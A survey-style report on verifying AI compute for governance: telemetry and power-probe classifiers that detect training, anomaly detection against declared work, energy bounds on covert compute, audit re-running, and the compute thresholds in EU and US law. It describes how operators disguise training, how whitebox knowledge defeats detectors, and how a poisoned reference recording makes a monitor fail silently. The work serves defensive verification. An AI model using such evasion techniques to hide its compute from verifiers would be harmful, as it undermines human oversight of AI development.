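Pinging is also the least tested of these methods. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on a network can tell one server's memory from another's. Most of the earlier systems listed in the draft needed a probe very close to the memory, such as a SIM card inside a phone or a protected area on the GPU's own host.

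## Can telemetry tell training from other work?

Many proposed rules would limit the training of large models but not their use. Rahman and Tajdari discuss a proposed international agreement that would monitor, restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but let finished models keep answering questions. To enforce such a rule, a verifier has to know whether a GPU is training a model or doing other work. A slow answer to a puzzle shows at most that another program was running, and a memory test shows only what the memory holds. In 2026, researchers published four attempts to recognise training by its effects on a chip's counters or power supply.

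### Why training leaves a trace

A language model answers a question using only forward passes, in which text passes through one layer of weights after another and a prediction comes out. Training also begins with a forward pass. A backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the error in the prediction, and a weight update adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

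The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, the chip does two operations per weight for each token. In the backward pass, it does two calculations of that size at each layer, one to find how the error depends on the layer's weights and one to find how it depends on the layer's inputs. The chip needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight for each token, which brings the total to the usual six.

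Training on a given text takes about three times as much energy as only running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint, since no disguise can remove the difference without also stopping the training. But a verifier who measures power does not know how much text the GPU is processing, and running the model on three times as much text takes about as much arithmetic as training.

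Their own measurements show that other work can be hard to tell from training. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them (35%) the number of operations per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. Processing a user's prompt can come especially close, because the chip works on many tokens at once, as it does in training.

A detector has to consider how activity changes over time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update distinguishes training more than anything else does. During the update, the chip reads each weight, does a few operations on it and writes it back, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs. Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters, and for each one the chip reads 12 bytes and writes 12 bytes, covering the weight and the running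 averages that guide the update. Moving those 96 GB takes an H100 about 32 milliseconds at 3 TB per second. Most of the arithmetic units do little during that time, so power drops. A counter that averages power over a second would barely register the dip, but a fast external probe can record it.

### Nine counters, read once per second

Rahman and Tajdari, who presented their work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried to detect training without a fast probe. They recorded the nine basic NVML counters once per second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were finished models at work, and 185 were other activity, such as scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining or idling. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised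 the training as something else. (The paper puts the number of distinct workloads at 162, but its own categories add up to 149 or 152.)

They cut the recordings into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window, including the average power, how much it varied, whether it rose and fell at regular intervals, and how quickly the memory filled up. They then classified each window with a random forest, which is a set of decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree classifies the window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, and the most common result becomes the forest's answer.

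The version intended for practical use first decides whether the work is AI at all and, if so, then decides whether it is training. For the training decision, it uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings and ignores the absolute levels of power and memory. Otherwise it might just learn how much power certain chips or models tend to draw.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly on runs that Rahman and Tajdari had not used to fit it. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that came from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, a rate that would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds hardly changed the accuracy. The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so a verifier can adjust the balance between missed training and false alarms without refitting it.

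The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer card were much less accurate, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips.

The 98.2% figure must include disguised training, because it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, although the paper introduces it as a result without disguises. The classifier had also seen other runs with the same disguises. For disguises it had never seen, the average is 92.2%, not the 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp quote. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, applies the 98.2% too narrowly, only to operators acting in good faith.

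How well a verifier can detect disguised training depends heavily on what the verifier and the operator each know. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, each time devising new disguises, measuring how many the existing classifier caught, and refitting it with the new examples.

| What the classifier had learned from | Disguised training it detected |
|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 0–100%, depending on the disguise |
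| Examples of the same disguise | 100% |
| Examples of other disguises; operator did not know the classifier | 95.2% on average, 59.1% at worst |
| Examples of other disguises; operator knew the previous version | 87.4% and 42.6% for two groups of disguises |
| Earlier rounds only; operator knew this very version | 6–100%, depending on the disguise |

The classifier reliably detects a disguise once it has been trained on examples of it, but it may miss an unfamiliar one. The 59.1% result shows that an operator can sometimes do fairly well without inside knowledge.

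Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even with unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because large training runs always use many GPUs, but the largest group tested was eight GPUs in one server. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to distinctive traffic over the fast links between GPUs. But their nine counters do not record that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected indirect effects, such as changes in power while the chips wait for data.

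Disguises can also leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. Some disguises raised the difference to 180–230 watts because they kept the main processor busy. A verifier with a meter on each server could use a large difference as an extra warning sign.

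### A probe on the power cable

An operator who controls the host can forge counter readings, however good the classifier is. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the funding website Manifund, gives this as a reason to move from counters to physical sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp, who had the same concern, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 that Amodo Design hosted for them. The probe is a coil that senses changes in the magnetic field around the cables, so the verifier can own it and needs no software on the operator's machine.

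Each recording lasts 5 seconds, with 10 million readings per second. The undisguised set contains 930 recordings. For each of 17 open language models, it has ten recordings of each of four kinds of work: three forms of training, and running the finished model. It also has ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads. Each recording is summarised by 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's power is spread over different frequencies. None depends on the overall strength of the current.

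A two-stage random forest distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, so very fast sampling was unnecessary. With 256 times fewer readings, accuracy was still about 95%.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When given examples of three disguises, the detector caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was the hardest disguise. It caught that one 48–88% of the time, a 95% interval that reflects differences between the 17 models. When the detector had examples of every disguise and only the language model was new, the interval for the hardest disguise rose to 86–100%. A new disguise is therefore a bigger problem for the detector than a new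 model, as it was with the counters.

Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the weight update. The random forest's features describe the whole 5 seconds, so a very short event hardly affects them. The rule checks for a brief, deep dip in the current with mostly low-frequency content and, if it finds one, changes a classification of "running a finished model" to "training". This raised detection of the hardest disguise to 98–100%.

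The rule was designed for the same disguise it was tested on, so the 98% result does not show how well it would work against an operator who knew about it. Its threshold was also chosen to cause no new false alarms in the undisguised recordings. When the threshold was set on some recordings and checked on others, it caused a few new false alarms.

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp's study nor Rahman and Tajdari's provides much evidence about busy commercial services. Gargiulo and Kulp used finished models only to process text, not to generate it. Rahman and Tajdari recorded models generating text, but they list serving many users at once as a gap in their data. Such services may make up a large part of the permitted work in an AI data centre, so false-positive rates there could be quite different from those in the studies.

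An operator may also object to the probe because a verifier with raw recordings might learn trade secrets. Researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. A verifier would learn much less from NVML's slow readings.

### What if the operator knows the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari call their last round, in which the operator could study the classifier's inner workings, a "disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that operators should normally be assumed to have this access. Two states that distrust each other would each insist on inspecting any detector that could be used to accuse them of a violation, so the operator would receive the classifier as a condition of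 the agreement and would not need to steal it.

For treaties, the post's argument is better, because even a secret detector might not stay secret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another post on the forum, describes a verification design that assumes the operator and verifier are hostile states with the world's most advanced hacking capabilities. Such an operator could probably steal a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari have already released their classifier and invited others to defeat it.

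Their view is more reasonable for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because the provider can keep its detector private and refit it without anyone's permission whenever it finds customers disguising their workloads in a new way.

The assumption also determines which detection rates matter. The rates of 43% and 87% apply when the verifier has refitted the classifier after seeing other informed disguises, and the operator knows only the previous version. If a treaty fixes one published detector for years, the operator can study it and adapt its disguise. The rates from before the refit, which were as low as 6%, then apply. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for updating the detector, and the parties would have to agree on each update.

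The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping measurement times and sample choices secret. This would make it harder to train only when nobody is measuring, but it would not help against a disguise that works all the time. The post also favours signals that are expensive to fake. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% across four models. At 69%, a run takes more than three times as long. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but the post concedes that an operator with non-commercial motives can pay and wait.

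*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish telemetry from training runs and other known work in a public archive, which anyone could use to build open detectors or try to defeat them. The post suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips that trains an open language model. Alps could supply recordings on a larger scale than existing studies have. The post acknowledges that volunteers would be "exactly the parties nobody is worried about". That matters less for a research archive than for a system meant to catch violations.

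### Is this the declared work?

Anyone designing a classifier to detect training has to anticipate, at least roughly, every way an operator might disguise it. A verifier could instead require the operator to declare all the work a GPU will do, record what that work looks like, and treat anything else as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a current probe on an H200, also hosted by Amodo Design.

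Kimpson recorded the declared work, which consisted of generating text, reading prompts and idling, using one small language model with 168 million parameters. He also recorded undisguised training, disguised training and non-AI work, for a total of 23.4 hours of electrical current readings.

The detector uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window tends to be isolated after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work alone, so it had no examples of training. He then set the threshold so that 95% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work scored below it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference recording.

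To avoid reacting to every odd window, the monitor looks at 5-second windows that start one second apart and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold. Kimpson ran it on recordings from a day that he had not used to build the reference. They contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden within declared work, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected, because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.)

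The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. Kimpson tested less than half an hour of text generation, which produced no false alarms but was too short to rule out a rate of about six per hour. The test day included no prompt reading, the kind of declared work that most resembles training.

For comparison, he fitted the same type of classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp used to labelled recordings from the same GPU. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during text generation. The isolation forest's main advantage in this test was therefore that it needed no examples of training. The figures for undeclared non-AI work in the next table come from Kimpson's test.

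| | "Is this training?" | "Is this the declared work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings the verifier needs | Training, other work and preferably many disguises | Every kind of declared work |
| Meaning of an alarm | The activity resembles known training | The activity is unlike the reference |
| Permitted work missing from the recordings | May pass or may cause an alarm | Should cause an alarm |
| Undeclared non-AI work | No alarms | In alarm 99.8% of the time |
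| Most suitable setting | A cloud whose customers may run anything | A site with a short, fixed list of permitted work |

Kimpson also found that a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar permitted work is hard to predict. He rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and applied it to his own. The version fitted only to undisguised work wrongly flagged 2.4% of his prompt-reading windows but completely missed one run of disguised training. The version also fitted to disguised work caught that run but flagged every prompt-reading window as training. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because his equipment differed somewhat from theirs and his detector reached 91% accuracy on their data instead of 97%.

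An alarm from the isolation forest does not show that anyone trained a model, because the detector gave similar scores to hidden training, open training and non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that performed training steps but discarded each weight update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but is not itself a finding of a violation.

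The 188 detections also cannot be compared directly with the lower rates in the other two studies, because Kimpson's recordings do not include the disguise that was hardest for those detectors, and he did not test an operator who adapts a disguise to the detector. The margin was also thin. Under the complete reference, the threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658.

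A verifier can also check a claim that a GPU was training a language model by comparing its telemetry with that of known training runs. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests this on a single GPU. Its detector learned its reference only from power recordings of training runs with Llama models. Training runs with Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to this reference, while running a finished model and training an image-recognition network were farther away. Training BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the detector's boundary. The result suggests that training runs of similar language models have similar patterns of power use over time, which could help an honest operator support its declaration. It does not show whether the detector could recognise deliberately hidden training.

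### How a reference recording fails

A real reference recording might leave out some declared work, or the operator might tamper with it. Kimpson tested both and distinguished loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms on declared work, from silent failures, in which it misses training and gives no sign of a problem.

Leaving a type of work out of the reference usually causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left out both idling and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time on the test day. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the mistake at once and could record the missing work.

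A verifier who only counts alarms won't notice this failure if the work left out of the forest's fitting data appears in the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson fitted the forest to text generation only, then set the threshold with recordings of both text generation and idling. Idle windows made up half of those recordings and received very high scores because the forest had not been fitted to idling. Since 95% of windows had to score below the threshold, it rose to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

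Training that gets into the reference has the same effect. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold. Those 18 made up about 5% of the total, the share that the rule allows to score above the threshold. Detection of the disguised run closest to declared work fell to zero. Detection also failed silently when the recordings used to fit the forest included training, because the forest learned to treat training as normal.

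The verifier can expose a silent failure by running known training on the GPU and checking whether the monitor flags it. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, so a single check would have revealed the fault. But the monitor with 18 windows of training in its threshold recordings still flagged over 99% of undisguised training and would have passed the same check. The verifier therefore needs to make its own examples of disguised training that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might, even though the detector was supposed to work without such examples.

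Recording conditions also affect the results. When Kimpson used about four minutes of text generation from a single day as the reference, the method flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. He recommends recording over several sessions. A commercial operator with many models and changing demand would need a far larger reference than one covering his three kinds of work, and he did not test how the resources required would grow.

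Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the recording and ensure that the operator cannot train during it. This is difficult because the recording has to come from the operator's own chip, and the verifier does not yet have a working monitor for that chip. He notes a similar problem in verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors have to establish that a template is genuine before comparing warheads with it. A classifier built elsewhere could screen the recordings for training, but the obvious candidate, the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector that had learned from disguises, would have rejected all of Kimpson's honest recordings of prompt reading.

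## Can power readings limit how much undeclared compute was done?

The current probe that Kimpson tested can detect that a GPU has done something other than its declared work, but not how many operations the undeclared work involved. Rules with a compute threshold depend on that number. Every operation uses some energy, so a power meter might at least give an upper limit on the number of operations.

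### From joules to operations

A verifier could subtract the energy that idling and declared work explain, then assume that all the rest went into hidden operations of the cheapest kind:

hidden operations ≤ (measured energy − idle energy − energy of declared work) ÷ least energy per operation

Suppose a meter on one GPU records 1,000 kilojoules in an hour, an average of 278 watts. Idling accounts for 280 kilojoules, and the operator declares 4 × 10^17 operations. The least energy-intensive operation on this chip uses 0.5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules). The limit on undeclared compute depends on how well the verifier knows how much energy the declared work used.

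| Energy per declared operation | Energy left unexplained | Hidden operations possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.8 picojoules | None | None |
| 1.8 picojoules, give or take 5% | Up to 36 kilojoules | 7.2 × 10^16 |
| Anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules | Up to 280 kilojoules | 5.6 × 10^17 |

In the last row, the GPU could have done more hidden work than declared work. If the verifier knows the GPU's idle power only to within a 40-watt range, the energy uncertainty over the hour grows by 144 kilojoules, enough for another 2.9 × 10^17 operations.

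### How wide is the gap on a real GPU?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these uncertainties on NVIDIA A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They express the result as β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the most work the GPU could have done in the same time in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and tamper-proof, that the declared work really ran, and that the operator controls everything else.

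Two limits apply to hidden work. It has to fit within the unexplained energy, and it has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. β is therefore the smaller of

u × (c_high − c_low) ÷ c_hidden + idle uncertainty ÷ (c_hidden × peak speed)

and

(1 − u) × g

Here u is the share of the GPU's capacity that declared work takes up. The energy used per operation is between c_low and c_high for declared work and at least c_hidden for hidden work. The factor g is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit ones, because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The first expression contains c_high − c_low because the verifier must accept any reading that an honest run could produce, even one using c_high per operation, while the operator may have done the same work using only c_low.

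Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation by timing and metering matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input values. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.88, because transistors use energy when they switch and some numbers cause more switching than others. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules.

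To measure the energy used by hidden work, researchers added increasing amounts of computation to a fixed 10-second window and recorded how much the energy rose. The least energy-intensive kind of computation used at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. Idle power, including a 5% allowance for meter error, ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts depending on what the GPU had just been doing.

With these values, β is greatest when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. So even when the number format is confirmed, a total energy reading cannot rule out more hidden work than the GPU could have done in 16-bit arithmetic at full capacity.

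The figure of 1.16 is pessimistic because it assumes the worst value of every uncertain quantity at once, which perhaps no real program can achieve. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues disguised extra work so that the total energy looked like that of an honest run, and hidden work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity went undetected. The true worst case for this type of GPU is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too high for a useful limit.

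### What does re-running the declared work add?

A verifier who re-runs the declared work on its own GPUs can measure how much energy that work uses, which removes most of the first term in the formula. The table shows how β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the same fractions to the fleet of 20,000 chips that could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

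| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations possible in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs as much as the language-model work they measured | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The GPU was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^24 |

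The fleet figures are only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s, not newer chips, and have no version of the formula for many GPUs that share a power supply. By these figures, power readings alone could not rule out a hidden run above 10^26 operations, but any of the lower values of β would rule one out.

The fall in β to 0.34 depends on two conditions. One is that the verifier's GPUs use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which seems reasonable for GPUs of the same model because measurements of three further A100s agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might apply between manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

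The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator's GPU ran. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. They could not vary the clock on their system, so they based the estimate on general knowledge of chips. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than before. The GPU could report its own clock speed, the site could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but no verifier can rely on any of these methods today.

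The next fall, to 0.071, assumes that the operator wants to do useful work. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments were 8-bit multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also measured one layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, in 8-bit form. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. They do not claim that all useful work needs this much energy, and an operator with more efficient software might use less. This step is much weaker evidence than a measurement of the operator's own GPUs would be.

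All the energy figures came from the GPUs' own counters, which the researchers could trust in their own experiment. A verifier's external meter would also record losses in the power supply and the energy used for cooling, which would loosen the bound.

### Looking for a large run in a site's power

The energy total doesn't show how power use varied over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used that variation to look for large training runs from outside the building. When thousands of GPUs train one model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once per second, so the whole site's power rises and falls with them.

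The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames:

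score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A frequency's strength is the logarithm of its power relative to the median for its frame. The penalty for each step prevents the method from linking unrelated peaks.

The method was tested on simulated recordings of a data centre in which one large job, either training or serving a model, accounted for 90% of the peak power. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected between 96% and 100% of undisguised training, depending on the drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% when there was no drift, but 23% when drift was moderate.

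An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which the H100 reports by default, detection fell to 32%.

The method also worked well against most of the eight ways of disguising training that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, catching at least 95% of the training in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but in tests on a small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

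A verifier can watch for longer than five minutes and combine the scores from several recordings. For each recording, the researchers found the share p of training-free recordings that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). A score in the top 1% gives a factor of at least 5, and a median score gives about 0.7. They multiplied the factors together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000, as it would after five scores in the top 1%. Over a day, this method caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

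These rates may not hold at a real site. The researchers based their model of training power on published measurements, but they invented their model of serving and did not compare it with recordings. Other periodic work can also cause alarms, and equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the grid could remove the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the servers.

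A detected rhythm also doesn't show how large the run is. At a site that is allowed to train small models but not large ones, the verifier would have to go back to the energy total, which gives only a weak bound.

Either method requires a meter at a known site. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice such a load but could not tell from its size that it came from AI, and a site with its own generators might go unnoticed.

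### Re-running a random sample

The energy bound takes for granted that the declared work really ran. To check this, a verifier could re-run some of it and compare the results. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a false record if 1% are false, and 3,000 checks give the same chance if only 0.1% are false. These numbers hold whether the operator has a million records or a trillion, so the number of checks need not grow with the size of the data centre.

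Because the formula counts records rather than operations, one false record could conceal as much computation as a thousand accurate records report. The verifier therefore has to limit the size of each record or check larger ones more often. The verifier also needs to know that the records are complete and that the operator did not write them after learning which ones it would have to produce.

Cankaya's design for rival states addresses this by recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers:

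1. A network tap copies the traffic and computes a hash of each piece. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The operator adds a list of claims about what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into an isolated audit room inside its own building.
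4. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and re-run the work.
5. If all of them agree, they release a short result. It need not reveal anything about the model or its users.

The operator fails the check if data are missing or do not match their hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate.

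Harmless rounding differences could also keep the results from matching. Cankaya argues that the audit computers can reproduce a result exactly if the operator records the GPU model, the weights, the software, how the work was divided between chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly while a model is serving users.

| Part of the design | What it adds to power readings | Access it needs | What exists |
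|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | A record of what went in and out | Every cable leaving the server group, with guards and inspections to prevent other routes | Commercial taps, for example at stock exchanges; the version for rival states still needs testing against attack |
| Signed hashes | Proof that the operator did not change the record later | A secure link from the taps to the verifier | Fast hashing circuits from research, but no commercial product known to Cankaya |
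| Re-running | Confirmation that declared work ran, and how much arithmetic it took | The operator's data and model, inside the audit room | An unoptimised program demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters |
| Resource accounting | An estimate of unused capacity | Results from the other parts | A sketch |

Resource accounting is the part that most directly addresses how much compute went undeclared. It would simulate how much memory and processing capacity the declared work should have occupied, then compare this with the output. If a group of GPUs could generate 100 million tokens in a day but the taps recorded only 60 million, 40% of the capacity is unaccounted for. That capacity may have been idle, which power readings could help to confirm. Cankaya mentions unpublished work by others on this but gives no method or results.

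The design suits serving better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little data with anything outside the group, so taps on the outer cables are enough. A training run may span the whole data centre, in which case the verifier has to treat the site as one group or tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya lists the second option as an open engineering problem.

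Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room, because they let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass needs about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 could do in 0.17 seconds at peak speed.

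### Limiting what each output may require

Re-running a program confirms that it produced its recorded output, but a training program would also pass this test. The verifier must either inspect the program, which may expose trade secrets, or find a limit that serving can meet but training cannot.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose such a limit, which they call compartmentalisation. The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and code, then divides the recorded traffic into input-output pairs. Each output must be reproducible from those weights and code, a small amount of input data and a small amount of compute. The verifier needs to know only the sizes and whether the results match, so the computation could be re-run on the operator's own hardware.

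At two bytes per token, a million-token prompt takes up about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens requires 2 terabytes, a million times as much, so reproducing the finished model would far exceed any limit set for prompts. If an operator divided the training into small steps, each with little new text, each step would still need the weights updated by the previous one. Those weights are not in the fixed set, so they would count as input, and for a trillion-parameter model they take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form.

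Compartmentalisation partly addresses the problem of unequal records, because it caps the compute behind each record. It depends on complete traffic records, so it needs the same taps and physical security as Cankaya's design. It also restricts only the use of the monitored chips. An operator could spend months generating text on them within the limits, and use that text to train a model on a smaller, undeclared cluster elsewhere.

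## What do compute rules require to be counted?

Laws with compute thresholds count the operations used to train a model. A GPU counter or a power meter measures everything a chip does, including work the law leaves out. Whether telemetry can support a claim of compliance therefore depends on which operations the law counts and how accurate the total must be.

### Which laws set a threshold?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A fleet of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would reach that number in about two weeks at a FLOP utilisation of 40%. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the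 EU market) must then evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two lower thresholds and explain how to count compute. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these parts of the Act and intends to follow the guidelines. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

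California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had the same threshold but also required the compute to have cost over $100 million. The state has since amended the law.

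| Rule | Amount of compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | The model is probably general-purpose, and its provider has documentation and copyright duties |
| EU guidelines | A modification that uses over a third of the original model's training compute | Whoever made the modification becomes the provider of the modified model |
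| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Over 10^26, and over $100 million in compute costs | Large developers need a safety plan and must report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Over 10^26 | Developers had to report to the federal government |

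By contrast, US export controls on AI chips depend mainly on a chip's rated performance, destination and buyer, so the number of operations it performs after the sale does not determine whether the seller needs a licence.

Serving users doesn't normally count towards any of these totals. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none of the regimes imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a finished model. A company could perform 10^27 operations answering questions and still be under every threshold in the table.

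The EU threshold was meant to pick out the most advanced models, but it has not changed as training runs have grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that compute for leading models doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in 20 months. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

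Because the threshold of 10^25 operations is outdated, accurate measurements matter most for smaller developers whose totals fall near it. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is above it on any plausible assumption about utilisation. Accuracy still matters somewhat for larger totals, because a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission then considers how far the total exceeds 10^25.

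### An estimate made before training starts

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes the method and any approximations.

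At that stage no telemetry from the run exists, so the utilisation in the estimate is a forecast. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must "closely monitor" its actual compute use during training and for as long as it continues to develop the model. This is the nearest the guidelines come to requiring measurement, but they let the provider choose the instrument and do not require it to submit the readings.

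Providers can choose between two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

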